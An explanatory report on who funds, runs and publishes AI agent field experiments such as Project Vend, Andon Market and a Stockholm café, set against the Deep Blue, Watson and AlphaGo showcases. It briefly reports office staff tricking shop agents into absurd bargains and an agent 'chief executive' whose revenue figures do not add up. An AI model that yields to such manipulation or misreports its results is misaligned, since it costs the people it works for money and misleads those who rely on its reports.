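# Commercial and reputational incentives behind AI agent field experiments

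## What agent field experiments are and who takes part in them

An AI agent is a language model (a program that reads and writes text) with tools and a goal, which acts over many steps with little human direction. In an agent field experiment, an agent works for days or months with real people, money or institutions rather than in a simulation. Since 2025, AI companies, startups and charities have let agents run a vending fridge, a gift shop, a café, fundraisers and trading accounts, and have published accounts of what happened. Most of these organisations sell models, sell tests of models or need donors, so they have interests beyond learning what agents can do, and it matters who pays for a trial and who reports the results.

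### Agents, scaffolds and benchmarks

Project Vend was a small shop in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Anthropic ran it with Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI models. *Project Vend*, Anthropic's account of roughly the first month, describes the agent's model, instructions and tools. The instructions told Claude Sonnet 3.7 that it owned a vending machine, had a starting balance, was to make a profit, and would go bankrupt if the balance fell below zero. The model could search the web, ask Andon Labs staff to do physical work for an hourly fee, chat with customers over Slack (an office messaging service) and change prices at the checkout. It could also keep notes, which it needed because the shop's full history was more text than the model could take in at once.

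The scaffold, which some engineers call a harness, is everything put around the model to let it do a long task, including the prompts, tools, memory and any helper agents. A shop's results in a good or bad month therefore depend on both the model and the scaffold, and outsiders can rarely tell how much each contributed. Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, the founders of Andon Labs, discussed this difficulty in Latent Space's *Reality*, a June 2026 podcast interview. A tester can tune the scaffold to each model, which brings out more of what the model can do, but it is hard to know when the tuning is finished. Or the tester can give every model the same plain scaffold, which may happen to suit one model better than another. Petersson and Backlund chose the plain scaffold for their benchmark.

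A benchmark is a fixed, repeatable test that gives each model a comparable score. Vending-Bench, which the founders of Andon Labs released in February 2025, puts a model in charge of a simulated vending business. The score is an amount of money, so it has no upper limit, whereas a percentage score stops separating models once they all get close to 100. Alex Heath reported in *What happens when AI runs a store*, a spring 2026 article in the newsletter Sources, that Andon Labs can run the test hundreds of times because the whole business is software.

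A simulation contains only what its designers thought of. If the agent writes to an outside organization, it gets a reply only if a programmer prepared one. In the field, customers haggle and officials ask for forms. But a field experiment can't be repeated exactly, because nobody can run the same month in a shop again with the same customers and a different model. Joel Becker donated to the AI Village, a long-running public trial in which several agents work side by side. In comments on the project's fundraising page, AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*, Becker said the reason for donating was that the project escapes the constraints of tasks that a computer can score. Becker also thought it unclear what anyone should learn from the project so far, since the sample was tiny and an outsider could not know how far to trust the set-up.

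The line between simulation and field experiment is also blurred. In Project Vend, the goods, the fridge and the customers were real, but the customers were Anthropic employees, the email tool could not send real email, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the model. Andon Market, the gift shop that Andon Labs later opened in San Francisco, has a street address and paid human staff. Even there, Andon Labs protects the staff by formally employing them itself and guaranteeing their pay, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported for Fortune in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*.

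Not everyone accepts the word "experiment". Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter for the news site SFGate who complained that people still have to rubber-stamp the agent's decisions, and doubted that the set-up could yield proper results. The complaint has some force, because one shop with one manager offers no comparison and so cannot show how often agents fail or whether a person would have done better. It can still serve the more modest aim of finding kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for.

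### Five experiments

Five trials come up again and again in this field, and Andon Labs had a hand in three of them.

Andon Market opened in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighbourhood in April 2026, and its owners told the agent, "Luna", to turn a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The founders signed a three-year lease, put $100,000 in a bank account and gave the agent a debit card, according to the account reproduced in *When an AI agent opens a new store*. The Stockholm café followed within weeks. Its agent, "Mona", runs on Google's Gemini model, and human baristas make the coffee, the Associated Press reported in Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). Mona started with a budget of $21,000, according to Landymore (2026) in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. The café was still open in November, when Tuutti (2026)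 wrote about it in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*.

Sage, a US charity, owns the AI Village and runs it through its website AI Digest. Alpha Arena is a trading contest run by the startup Nof1. blocmates' *nof1.ai Introduces Alpha Arena, a Platform for AI-Powered Trading Competitions* (2025) describes how it opened with six models, each with $10,000 of real money on a cryptocurrency exchange. Nof1's backers are SUI Group, a listed company that invests in the Sui blockchain, and the London hedge fund Karatage, according to TokenPost's *AI Trading Startup Nof1 Tests Whether Autonomous Models Can Beat Hedge Funds*.

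| Experiment | Who runs it | Who pays | Whose model | Who publishes | Began |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Anthropic provides the space; its write-up names no source for the starting money | Anthropic (at first Claude Sonnet 3.7) | Anthropic | By March 2025 |
| AI Village | Sage, through AI Digest | Donors, among them Open Philanthropy, the Foresight Institute and individuals | Several developers | AI Digest | By June 2025 |
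| Alpha Arena | Nof1 | Nof1 and its backers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and others | Nof1 | 17 October 2025 |
| Andon Market | Andon Labs | The founders of Andon Labs (one employee also named Anthropic) | Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | Andon Labs and the press | April 2026 |
| Stockholm café | Andon Labs | Andon Labs | Google (Gemini) | Andon Labs and the press | Mid-April 2026 |

Reports disagree about who pays for Andon Market. The store's lead employee told a reporter that Anthropic and "its Andon Labs arm" would cover rent and operations for three years, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). According to other reports, the founders are putting up the money. Andon Labs is a separate company, not an arm of Anthropic, so the employee may well have been wrong about the funding too. Or Anthropic may contribute something, such as free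 use of the model, that an employee would loosely describe as covering operations. The source of the money affects which motives to suspect, because if Anthropic pays, a developer is sponsoring a public trial of its own model, whereas otherwise a startup is spending its own money on a shop and presumably expects some return.

### The parties

A developer such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google trains models and controls model access, which includes free credits, early versions and inside information. Its models can be used in a field experiment that it doesn't run, because anyone with a paid account can build an agent on a commercial model. Evaluation startups such as Andon Labs, the main example in this report, test models or agents for profit, and their customers are often developers. Nof1 is also a startup, but its business is trading. A nonprofit such as Sage has donors rather than customers.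 Those donors may care about science, public awareness or both, and the nonprofit has to guess how much they care about each.

The host provides the premises and often the customers. By August 2025 Andon Labs had put seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related companies (*Safety Report August 2025*, 2025). Staff there like to trick the agents, usually several times a day at each site, so they serve as an unpaid red team (people who try to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses). Andon Labs conceded that this may make the experiments less realistic, since ordinary shoppers rarely try to trick a vending machine.

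Journalists sometimes take part in the experiments they report on. Ahead of a Fortune conference in June 2026, about 25 of the magazine's editors and reporters tested an Andon Labs agent that was supposed to buy supplies for the event. Petersson then spoke on stage at the conference, and Lichtenberg wrote about the experiment for Fortune. Anthropic had even more roles in Project Vend than Fortune had in this test. It supplied the model, the premises and the customers, and published the findings.

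Bystanders are people affected by an experiment who never agreed to take part. In Stockholm they include the wholesalers who took Mona's orders and the officials who handled an application for outdoor seating. In San Francisco they include shoppers at Andon Market. When an Axios reporter visited the shop, the agent picked up a conversation there and posted a note about the reporter's presence on its touchscreen, which is how one customer learned that the agent was listening.

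### What a party can gain

There are four things to gain from a field experiment: revenue, publicity, information and recruits. Andon Labs has had some of each.

Its main business is testing models for developers before release, according to Sources. It won Anthropic as a customer by building tests, setting them up on a server and letting the company use them free until somebody there decided they were worth paying for, as the founders told Latent Space. In September 2026 it also opened Pion, the platform on which it runs its own businesses, to outside organisations as a research preview. On publicity, the website of Andon Market told visitors that the shop had been on the front page of The New York Times. On recruits, the company's hiring page, Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, called the vending machine at Anthropic "a huge hit" and boasted of almost a million views for the Vending-Bench paper.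 (Y Combinator is an investor that backs young startups.)

These gains reinforce one another, and the founders' advice to newcomers puts publicity before revenue. When the interviewers at Latent Space asked how a newcomer gets to work with a big developer, the founders suggested building a novel test that separates strong models from weak ones, publishing it and trying to get some traction. They said some developer would probably then take an interest.

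Organisers stress the information they gain from these experiments. Anthropic wrote that the economic usefulness of models depends on whether they can work for days or weeks without human help, and that it needed data on this. Such data is useful to safety researchers, product managers and anyone who wants to sell agents to shopkeepers, so an organiser that sincerely wants information may still want it for commercial reasons. Nonprofits can have reputational and financial incentives too. AI Digest told donors that it aimed to build a large audience and a reputation for good work, and that research credits from model providers could pay for running the AI Village around the clock.

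### Motive, effect and distortion

People who call an experiment "just marketing" usually make three claims at once, about motive, effect and distortion. Each needs its own evidence. The first claim is about why a party took part, which contracts, budgets and hiring pages can help show. The second is about what the publication brought about, such as new customers, new donors or a public more used to AI managers, and the evidence for it is what readers, buyers and funders did next. The third is that the published findings give readers a false picture, and testing it requires comparing the published account with the logs or repeating the trial.

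Motive is the hardest of the three to determine, because people have several at once. Petersson told Sources that the company wants to show the public something in the real world that is plainly more than a chatbot. The founders told Latent Space that they choose projects by asking what would be fun, and that a real vending machine also seemed "maybe" scientifically useful. Hanna Petersson, who works on the Stockholm café, said the aim was to see what ethical questions arise when an AI employs people, a remark Landymore took from the Associated Press. These motives are compatible with one another and with wanting customers.

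Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, separated the motive for the experiment from what it might teach better than most critics do. Barmann saw no clear purpose in Andon Market beyond marketing for the startup, and admitted that writing about the shop served the company's interests, but still thought the shop might show what is coming at ordinary businesses.

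An experiment's motive, its commercial effect and the accuracy of its findings can vary independently, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a company sells an agent that books appointments for dentists. To attract customers, it runs the agent at one clinic for two months and publishes the full log, which shows 36 errors in 1,200 bookings, a rate of 3%. Forty new clinics sign up. The company ran the experiment to increase sales and succeeded, and the published error rate is correct. Now suppose a retired dentist with no commercial interest tries the same agent over a weekend, sees it make 20 bookings without a mistake, and writes that it does not make mistakes. If the true error rate is 3% and errors are independent, the chance of 20 correct bookings in a row is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, so the dentist could easily mislead readers while reporting the results honestly.

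The company could also mislead readers without publishing a false number. Suppose it had run the trial at five clinics and published only the log from the one that went best. That log would still be accurate, but readers would infer too low an error rate and couldn't detect the mistake from the log. The company's interest in sales is a good reason to ask whether there were other clinics, but it doesn't show that there were any.

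## Corporate showcases from Deep Blue to AlphaGo

Companies staged public trials of their machines long before AI agents existed, and enough time has passed to see their effects. Three of these trials became famous. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Watson, an IBM system that answered questions in ordinary English, won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. AlphaGo, from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the board game Go, in 2016.

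| | Deep Blue | Watson | AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| When and where | May 1997, New York | Broadcast in February 2011 from an IBM laboratory | March 2016, Seoul |
| Result | Deep Blue 3.5, Kasparov 2.5 | Watson $77,147, Ken Jennings $24,000, Brad Rutter $21,600 | AlphaGo 4, Lee 1 |
| Prize | $700,000 for the winner, $400,000 for the loser | $1 million for first place | $1 million for the winner |
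| Who set the terms | IBM, in talks with Kasparov | The show's producers and IBM | DeepMind, in talks with Lee |
| Main technical account | 2001 | 2010, with more in 2012 | January 2016, with more in 2017 |

### Deep Blue as an IBM event

An earlier Deep Blue lost 4–2 to Kasparov in Philadelphia in 1996, and IBM valued the "free favorable advertising" from that match at over $250 million, according to the computer-chess researchers Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*. The prize fund for the rematch more than doubled, to $1.1 million. Challengers normally had to get through a series of qualifying matches to play the champion. Schaeffer and Plaat, who admired the machine, wrote that IBM had bought rather than earned the right to play Kasparov. The world title was not at stake, as Chabris pointed out in *Brave New Chess World*.

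IBM organised the match, and the Association for Computing Machinery agreed to officiate, according to *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007). The games took place on a set built for television that resembled a professor's study. *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (The New York Times, 1997) reported that C. J. Tan, IBM's project manager, oversaw both the research and the negotiations with Kasparov. The rules also let IBM adjust the machine during the match. In *IBM OWES MANKIND A REMATCH*, an essay for Time magazine, Kasparov complained that IBM had been "player, organizer, arbitrator and sponsor" all at once. "Arbitrator" was an exaggeration, since the Association for Computing Machinery officiated, but Schaeffer and Plaat thought he had a point because IBM paid all the supposedly impartial people. They didn't doubt the officials' integrity, and they noted that the arrangement had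 not bothered Kasparov in 1996, when he won.

More than 300 journalists got accreditation, although IBM's press room had space for 90. Five of the six games sold out an auditorium of up to 500 seats. Business Standard reported a million hits a day on the match website and a bill of about $5 million for staging the event. (A hit is a request for a single file, so the number of visitors was much smaller.)

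IBM later estimated its free publicity at $500 million, a hundred times that bill. IBM had a stake in this estimate, and such figures are usually calculated by pricing the coverage as if it were paid advertising. They do not measure sales. They may also include coverage that no company would buy, such as the reports after game three, which were mostly about Kasparov's hints of cheating. Schaeffer and Plaat also reported that IBM's shares rose more than $4 after game two and more than $10 by the end, to a record high. It's hard to know how much of that rise the match caused without a comparison with the rest of the market.

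### The request for the logs

Kasparov's hints of cheating stemmed from game two. He offered a pawn, expecting the machine to take it, as chess programs usually did. Deep Blue continued its attack instead, and he eventually resigned. By the next day, chess players on the internet had shown that he could have drawn. Kasparov could not understand how a program could find one subtle bishop move and then miss an "easy" draw, and he suggested that a person might have intervened.

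Kasparov asked for the logs, printouts of the lines of play the program had considered, but IBM declined. Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster who had helped train the machine, later said that nobody would expect a human player to reveal every variation in the middle of a match. IBM agreed to seal each day's printouts but did not promise that Kasparov would ever see them, according to Fine's MSNBC report, *Deep Blue wins in final game of match*.

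Benjamin's argument is reasonable for a sporting contest, but it stopped applying when the match ended. Hoekenga writes that IBM gave Kasparov the printouts the day after the last game, but Kasparov wrote in Time, about two weeks after the match, that he still had not received the complete printouts. Both may be right if the first batch was incomplete. IBM later put the logs on its website.

There was no real evidence of human help, and Deep Blue's play had a more ordinary explanation. Schaeffer and Plaat wrote that Deep Blue had spent about 15 minutes on the bishop move, against a normal three. Its original choice won material but gave Kasparov good play, and its search revealed this in time for it to switch. The draw was a few moves beyond the depth it could search. Kasparov's computer adviser, Frederick Friedel, also tested the games on Fritz, a commercial program. Fritz matched 80% of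 Deep Blue's moves within about a minute and most of the rest after six or eight hours, but it never found perhaps 1% of them. That 1% is consistent with human interference, but also with Deep Blue being a better program than Fritz.

The secrecy bothered some scientists too. Daniel Sleator, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, where the project began, told Fine that it was highly unusual for research and accused the team of "self-aggrandizing greed". Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) published the full technical account, *Deep Blue*, four years after the match, when Murray Campbell was the only one of the three still at IBM. They describe how the program gave a rook about half the usual credit for standing on a column that its own pawn blocked but could soon open. This made the program more likely to delay opening the column, and they call the feature critical in game two. Benjamin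 had explained much the same idea to The New York Times within a week of the match. IBM's team was therefore fairly open about its ideas early on, but outsiders didn't have enough detail to check them.

IBM advertised the machine's speed as 200 million positions a second, and its company history page, *Deep Blue*, still uses that number. In the 2001 paper, Campbell and colleagues also report speeds, giving close to 200 million in quiet positions, about 100 million in tactical ones, and an average of 126 million across the match's longer searches. The advertised figure was roughly accurate for quiet positions but well above that average.

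### The rematch that never happened

Kasparov challenged IBM to ten games over 20 days, winner take all. He wanted to see the logs of ten Deep Blue games against a neutral player beforehand, and wanted someone other than IBM to organise the match. Tan called a rematch interesting, but the team would not commit to one. "There are a lot of great chess players," said Joe Hoane, one of the programmers. IBM then retired the machine, which ended up at the Smithsonian. KubeDojo's *Deep Blue*, an online history, dates the retirement to September 1997.

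Deep Blue had run on an RS/6000 SP, a computer that IBM sold to businesses, with special chess chips added. IBM kept improving the product line after Deep Blue stopped playing, and on 2 September it announced that the RS/6000 SP was now 58% faster. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on September 2nd* still lists that announcement under "Improved Chess-Playing Supercomputer", which suggests that the match had advertised the hardware well.

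IBM had clear reasons to stop, since another win would have drawn less attention than the first and a loss would have spoiled the publicity from it. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chess chip, said in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005) that the press no longer found the contest very interesting.

Stopping there also left the machine's strength uncertain, because six games are a small sample. Suppose two players are exactly equal and draw half their games, as Kasparov and Deep Blue did in 1997. Each then wins about 39% of six-game matches, and the rest end level. A player that can retire after its first match win has a 39% chance of doing so after one match, 62% within two and 77% within three. Being able to choose the last match therefore raises a player's chance of retiring as the winner, although this example does not model Deep Blue itself, which IBM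 improved a great deal between its two matches. Schaeffer and Plaat thought that Kasparov had played the better chess overall, and that Deep Blue had not yet shown it could beat the other top grandmasters.

Kasparov later had a chance to play and seems to have turned it down. Hsu left IBM, spent what he called a small personal fortune on the rights to the chess chip, and offered a match himself. *Awaiting foreign flavours* (Quah, 2000), a newspaper chess column, summarised an open letter in which Hsu said that Kasparov's agent eventually replied that Kasparov did not want to be involved "in any way". This is only Hsu's account, but IBM's refusal is not the only reason that no third match took place.

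Deep Blue's scientific value is harder to judge. IBM credits it with influencing drug discovery, financial modelling and data mining, and says it built on the experience when it launched a Deep Computing Institute in 1999. Lessons about making hundreds of processors work together could well have carried over, but the chess chip did not, and Hsu concluded that it was not commercially viable without a redesign. The program also learned little for itself, because the team set most of its chess knowledge by hand. IoT World Today's *25 Years Ago Today* (2022) quotes a later interview in which Campbell said that machine learning had driven most of the progress in AI since 1997. In The New York Review of Books' *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov compared Deep Blue's intelligence to that of a programmable alarm clock.

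IBM's description of Deep Blue has also changed. Hsu recalled that the company was careful not to call the machine artificial intelligence during the match. IBM's history page now presents the win as a sign of a future in which AI could simulate human thinking.

### Watson from the quiz show to the clinic

IBM had less control over *Jeopardy!* than over the chess match because it didn't own the show. Contestants hear and read a clue, race to press a buzzer, and lose money for a wrong answer. The producers made Watson press a physical buzzer, according to the journalist Stephen Baker's *Final Jeopardy* (2011). But IBM and the producers left out clues that used pictures or sound, and Watson received each clue as electronic text. It could also time the buzzer more consistently than a person. A fair share of its winning margin may have come from speed, since Jennings and Rutter knew many of the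 same answers.

During the broadcast, Watson wrongly answered "Toronto" when asked for a US city. It had bet only $947, because it estimated how likely each of its answers was to be right and bet accordingly. Watson's technical record came out much sooner than Deep Blue's. David Ferrucci, who led the project, and colleagues had already described this design in *AI Magazine* in 2010, and a special issue of IBM's research journal followed in 2012.

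IBM then set out to sell Watson to hospitals and health insurers. The pitch had some logic, since medicine has far more literature than any doctor can read, and ranking possible quiz answers by confidence sounds similar to ranking possible diagnoses. But a quiz clue has one agreed answer, which usually appears in some text, while a cancer patient's record is full of gaps and abbreviations, and good doctors may disagree about the treatment.

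The best-documented disappointment was at MD Anderson, a large cancer centre in Houston, which began building a Watson-based adviser for its doctors in 2012. University auditors later found that the centre had spent about $62 million on the project without using the system with patients. They mainly examined contracts and spending, and did not judge whether the technology worked. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents about a different product, Watson for Oncology. According to the documents, it had given "unsafe and incorrect" treatment advice, and its makers had trained it largely on a small number of invented cases.

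By then IBM had made health a separate business, Watson Health, which it launched in 2015. It spent roughly $4 billion buying companies that held medical data and imaging software. In January 2022 it agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics assets to the investment firm Francisco Partners, reportedly for more than $1 billion. Much of what it sold came from those acquisitions and had little to do with the quiz machine. IBM kept the Watson name, and in 2023 it launched watsonx, a set of tools for building on language models.

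Watson did beat two outstanding quiz players, under rules the audience could mostly see. The mistake was treating the win as evidence about cancer care, which the quiz had not tested. IBM needed to try Watson with oncologists to learn whether it could advise them, and it was selling the product while it was still finding out.

### AlphaGo and the papers behind it

In January 2016, DeepMind's David Silver and colleagues described AlphaGo in the journal *Nature* and reported its 5–0 win over the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. The program combined a search through possible moves with two neural networks, one that suggested promising moves and one that estimated who was winning. The paper let outside experts study the method before the match with Lee, although DeepMind kept improving the program in the meantime.

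The match was fixed at five games, so play continued after AlphaGo won the first three. Lee then won the fourth with a move that AlphaGo was unprepared for. During the game, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, announced that the program had made a mistake at move 79, when its estimated chance of winning was still about 70%, and that this estimate dropped sharply only around move 87. Kasparov had asked IBM for roughly this kind of information in 1997. DeepMind disclosed only a little and chose what to disclose, but it did so within hours and about a game that its program lost.

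DeepMind puts the audience at more than 200 million people. The match's publicity value is harder to document than its effect on government funding. Within days, the South Korean government announced about one trillion won (some $860 million) for AI research over five years. The match also advertised Google's hardware, as Deep Blue had advertised IBM's RS/6000 SP. Two months after the match, Google revealed that AlphaGo had run on specialised chips Google had designed, called tensor processing units, which it later rented to cloud customers.

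DeepMind also decided when AlphaGo would stop competing. It retired the program in May 2017, after a 3–0 win over the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, and released 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself. The research continued, and in October 2017 *Nature* published a paper on AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games and won all 100 games against the version that had played Lee. AlphaZero then applied nearly the same method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. DeepMind did not release its code, but the papers were detailed enough for volunteers to build Leela Zero, an open program with the same design, and for Facebook's researchers to build another. These independent reconstructions were a stronger check than most corporate demonstrations have had.

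DeepMind's later systems drew on AlphaGo to different degrees. AlphaTensor, which found faster ways to multiply matrices in 2022, and AlphaProof, which helped DeepMind reach silver-medal standard on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, both build directly on AlphaZero. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, uses a different method. It brought Hassabis and John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The fame and confidence that DeepMind gained from the Go match may have helped the project, but AlphaFold's success is weak evidence that the match itself advanced biology.

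### From the board to the shop

Sponsors have similar control over agent field experiments. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs chose the customers and the tools, much as IBM chose the room and negotiated the rules. An organiser can also end a trial after a good month, or replace the model and restart the measurements, and it usually holds the only full record.

The last of these matters more in a shop than it did in chess. Every move of game two was public, so strangers on the internet could find the missed draw without IBM's help. With a shop, outsiders see a profit figure and some anecdotes, while the messages, orders and human corrections behind them stay private unless the organiser publishes them.

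A shop also has no opponent. Kasparov had money and a reputation at stake and journalists to complain to, and he used that position to press for Deep Blue's logs. A customer who gets a bad deal from a vending machine has much less reason to demand its records.

Finally, a game has fixed rules and a clear winner. IBM could present the 4–2 result of 1996 only as a loss, however much advertising it got from the match. If an AI-run shop loses money, its organisers can say that they learned a lot, and they may well be right. Public contests between rival models again provide a clear score, but a shop has one only if its organisers announce in advance how long the trial will run and how much profit would count as success.

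## How developers and evaluation firms share the work and the control

Anthropic's two write-ups of Project Vend, from June and December 2025, give no planned length or profit target. Anthropic called the project a "free-form experiment". The closest thing to a success criterion is in *What Is Claude?*, a New Yorker article in which Lewis-Kraus wrote that the company would have taken insolvency as a sign that the model wasn't ready to manage a business. That standard is easy to meet, because a shop with enough starting money can lose some every week for months and stay solvent. The starting balance is blank in the copy of the agent's instructions that Anthropic published.

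Still, both companies and several reporters have described how the shop worked, so it is possible to trace who controlled each step.

### From the pitch to the write-up

The idea came from Andon Labs. The startup's founders told Latent Space that Anthropic was already an early customer, for which they ran dangerous-capability tests that were never published. After releasing Vending-Bench, they wanted to try the same thing with a real vending machine. They expected vandals to wreck one in a public place, so they pitched the project to their contacts at Anthropic, who offered them space. By their account, the project grew out of the startup's own benchmark rather than a developer's marketing plan. Anthropic's account is compatible with this, describing a physical shop as the "logical next step" after the simulation.

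Andon Labs built the first version in about three days, reusing nearly all the Vending-Bench code and replacing the simulated parts, such as sales, with real ones. The founders expected the agent, which Anthropic nicknamed Claudius, to study sales figures and adjust its range of snacks. Instead, Anthropic's staff used Slack to order odd specialty items, which in effect changed the task from stocking a fridge to running a personal shopping service. The shop was not designed for this, but the founders said these orders produced most of the interest and insights.

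Anthropic supplied the model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, although a year later the founders recalled it as Sonnet 3.5. Andon Labs supplied most of the rest, including the labour. Its staff also played the wholesaler or, according to Lewis-Kraus, received the agent's messages to wholesalers first, so in both accounts the agent reached its suppliers only through a person.

People also controlled the agent's spending. Even in phase two, Anthropic withheld any means of payment so that the agent would always check with a human before buying. Andon Labs described similar arrangements in its August 2025 safety report, which covers seven machines at several companies, so the details may not all apply to Anthropic's shop. Its staff approved purchases, paid refunds by hand, and reminded agents of the profit goal when customers had talked the agents into absurd bargains. Without this help the agents would probably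 have lost more money. Lichtenberg described the premise of the Anthropic shop as a business that an agent runs "with no human input", which doesn't match either company's description.

Both companies seem to hold large parts of the record. Customers wrote to the agent on Anthropic's Slack, and Andon Labs exports its agents' histories and has other models search them for misbehaviour. But Andon Labs' founders told Latent Space that they skim the logs, sometimes have a model go through them, and are probably missing some things.

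The experiment continued after phase one, which covered "about a month" of the shop's operation. Anthropic acknowledged that there was no clean break between the phases because work on the set-up continued throughout, and the shop was still running when the founders spoke to Latent Space in 2026. The important decision was therefore when to publish and which weeks to count as "before" and "after". Anthropic made that decision for its own write-ups, published on 27 June and 18 December 2025. Andon Labs published its safety report between those dates.

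| Step | Who did it | What that party could influence |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing the shop | Andon Labs | The type of business and the goal |
| Providing premises and customers | Anthropic | How hard customers push the agent, and which features the office allows |
| Supplying the model | Anthropic | Which version the agent runs on |
| Building the scaffold | Andon Labs, with adjustments by both companies in phase two | How much of the model's ability shows |
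| Restocking and purchasing | Andon Labs, with help from staff in Anthropic's other offices | How many of the agent's mistakes cost money |
| Keeping the records | Apparently both | Which episodes anyone can check later |
| Dividing the project into phases | Anthropic | Which weeks readers compare |
| Writing the reports | Anthropic on its shop, Andon Labs on its seven machines together | Which results readers see |

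### The shop's results and its missing accounts

For phase one, Anthropic published a chart of the shop's net value over time. The steepest fall came when the agent bought a lot of tungsten cubes and sold them at a loss. Lewis-Kraus reported that a sale of cubes on a single day in April cut the shop's net worth by 17%. Anthropic also reported that the agent passed up $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and that it raised a price in response to demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95. Readers can't tell from these examples how often the agent made mistakes, because Anthropic gave no count of the ordinary sales that went right.

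By phase two the shop had four machines, two in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. Anthropic charted weekly profits from March to December 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes heavy losses in April and May and a profit every week from October. The chart combines all the sites, so profits from one busy machine could have offset losses at the others. Anthropic also published margins for the 15 best-selling products. A branded stress ball had a margin of more than 40%, according to The Decoder, while hats with the shop's name on them lost 50%.

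The companies installed a second agent, "Seymour Cash", as Claudius's chief executive to make Claudius give more weight to profit. After Seymour's arrival, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests for leniency toward customers and approved about eight times as many. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money despite Seymour.

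The 80% figure measures the number of discounts, not their dollar value. Suppose a shop gives 100 discounts of $3 and ten refunds of $15 in one month, at a total cost of $450. The next month it gives 20 discounts and 30 refunds of the same sizes. Discounts are down 80%, but the total cost has risen to $510. These numbers are invented because Anthropic published only the changes, not the amounts. To its credit, it did report the refunds next to the discounts and point out that a refund gives up the whole sale.

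The largest gap in the published information concerns costs. Anthropic published no income statement, and the copy of the instructions that omits the starting balance also leaves Andon Labs' hourly fee blank. It is unclear from either write-up whether the charted profits account for that fee or for the cost of running the models. Labour costs alone could determine whether such a shop makes money. Andon Labs reported total sales of just over $14,000 for its seven machines by late August 2025, about $2,000 each. At a 30% margin, each machine would have earned about $600 since its installation, enough for 20 hours of restocking at $30 an hour.

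Revenue is almost as hard to find. The best evidence in the December write-up is a message from Seymour congratulating Claudius on a day's revenue of $408.75. Seymour sets a target of $15,000 for the quarter, more than all seven of Andon Labs' machines had sold by late August, and gives revenue so far as $2,649.20 and the remaining gap as $12,287.25. Those two numbers add up to $63.55 less than the target, so an agent's messages are less reliable than a ledger.

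The logs contain employees' private messages, and few readers of a company blog want to see a vending machine's invoices, so there are ordinary reasons to leave such things out. But without the accounts, outsiders can't confirm that the shop was profitable after labour and computing costs. They also can't check what Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told Lichtenberg in June 2026. He said that the machine was doing so well after six months that it became "a bit boring", and that humans probably couldn't do much better after a year. The first claim roughly fits Anthropic's chart. In late August 2025, about five months after the charted period begins, Andon Labs still reported that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, and the unbroken run of profitable weeks began in October. Testing the second claim would require a comparison with a human shopkeeper, and neither company has reported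 one.

### Why the shop improved

The shop changed in many ways between its spring losses and its autumn profits. The model went from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Claudius got a system for tracking customers, a web browser, a way to collect payment before ordering, and a stock list showing what each item had cost. New instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. It also got a chief executive and a colleague, "Clothius", that designed merchandise. Andon Labs bought a laser engraver, which made it much easier to sell tungsten cubes at a profit. Anthropic also noted that customers had begun to tire of pressing for discounts.

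Any of these could explain part of the improvement, and some may have worked only together. The model and the tools alone allow four combinations of old and new, but the write-ups essentially compare only the old pair with the new pair. If a weekly loss of $100 became a weekly profit of $100, the whole $200 might have come from the model, or from the tools, or the new model might have been the first that could use the tools properly. A business choosing a model wants to know how much the model helped, and a business that already has one wants to know how much the tools helped.

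Anthropic judged that forcing the agent to follow procedures was among the most useful changes, that Clothius helped, and that the chief executive did not. These judgments carry some weight because they come from people who watched the shop for months, and because Anthropic gave so much credit to checklists even though it sells models. But they are impressions rather than measurements. A heading in The Decoder went further and ranked structure above raw intelligence as the source of the profits, but the published figures can't support a ranking.

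The founders told Latent Space that with a newer Sonnet model, the same two agents divided the work sensibly. Seymour, the chief executive, handled new projects, and Claudius handled daily requests. This suggests that the value of having a chief executive depends on the model, and that it may have been a bad idea only with the earlier one.

The companies could have separated some of these causes. They had machines in three cities, so they could have introduced the chief executive in London first and compared the sites. They could also have run the old model with the new tools in simulation. Neither write-up reports such a comparison. Changing many things at once is a sensible way to get a struggling shop to work, but it leaves readers unable to tell which change to copy.

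### From a loss-making shop to AI middle managers

The most contested claim in Anthropic's June write-up, which came after the bad results, was that the experiment suggested AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon". Anthropic admitted that this might seem counterintuitive. Critics drew the opposite lesson. Futurism wrote that the affair seemed to show how bad AI is at managing things in the real world. The trade publication VendingMarketWatch, in *Can AI run a successful vending business?*, judged that the agent had failed as an operator.

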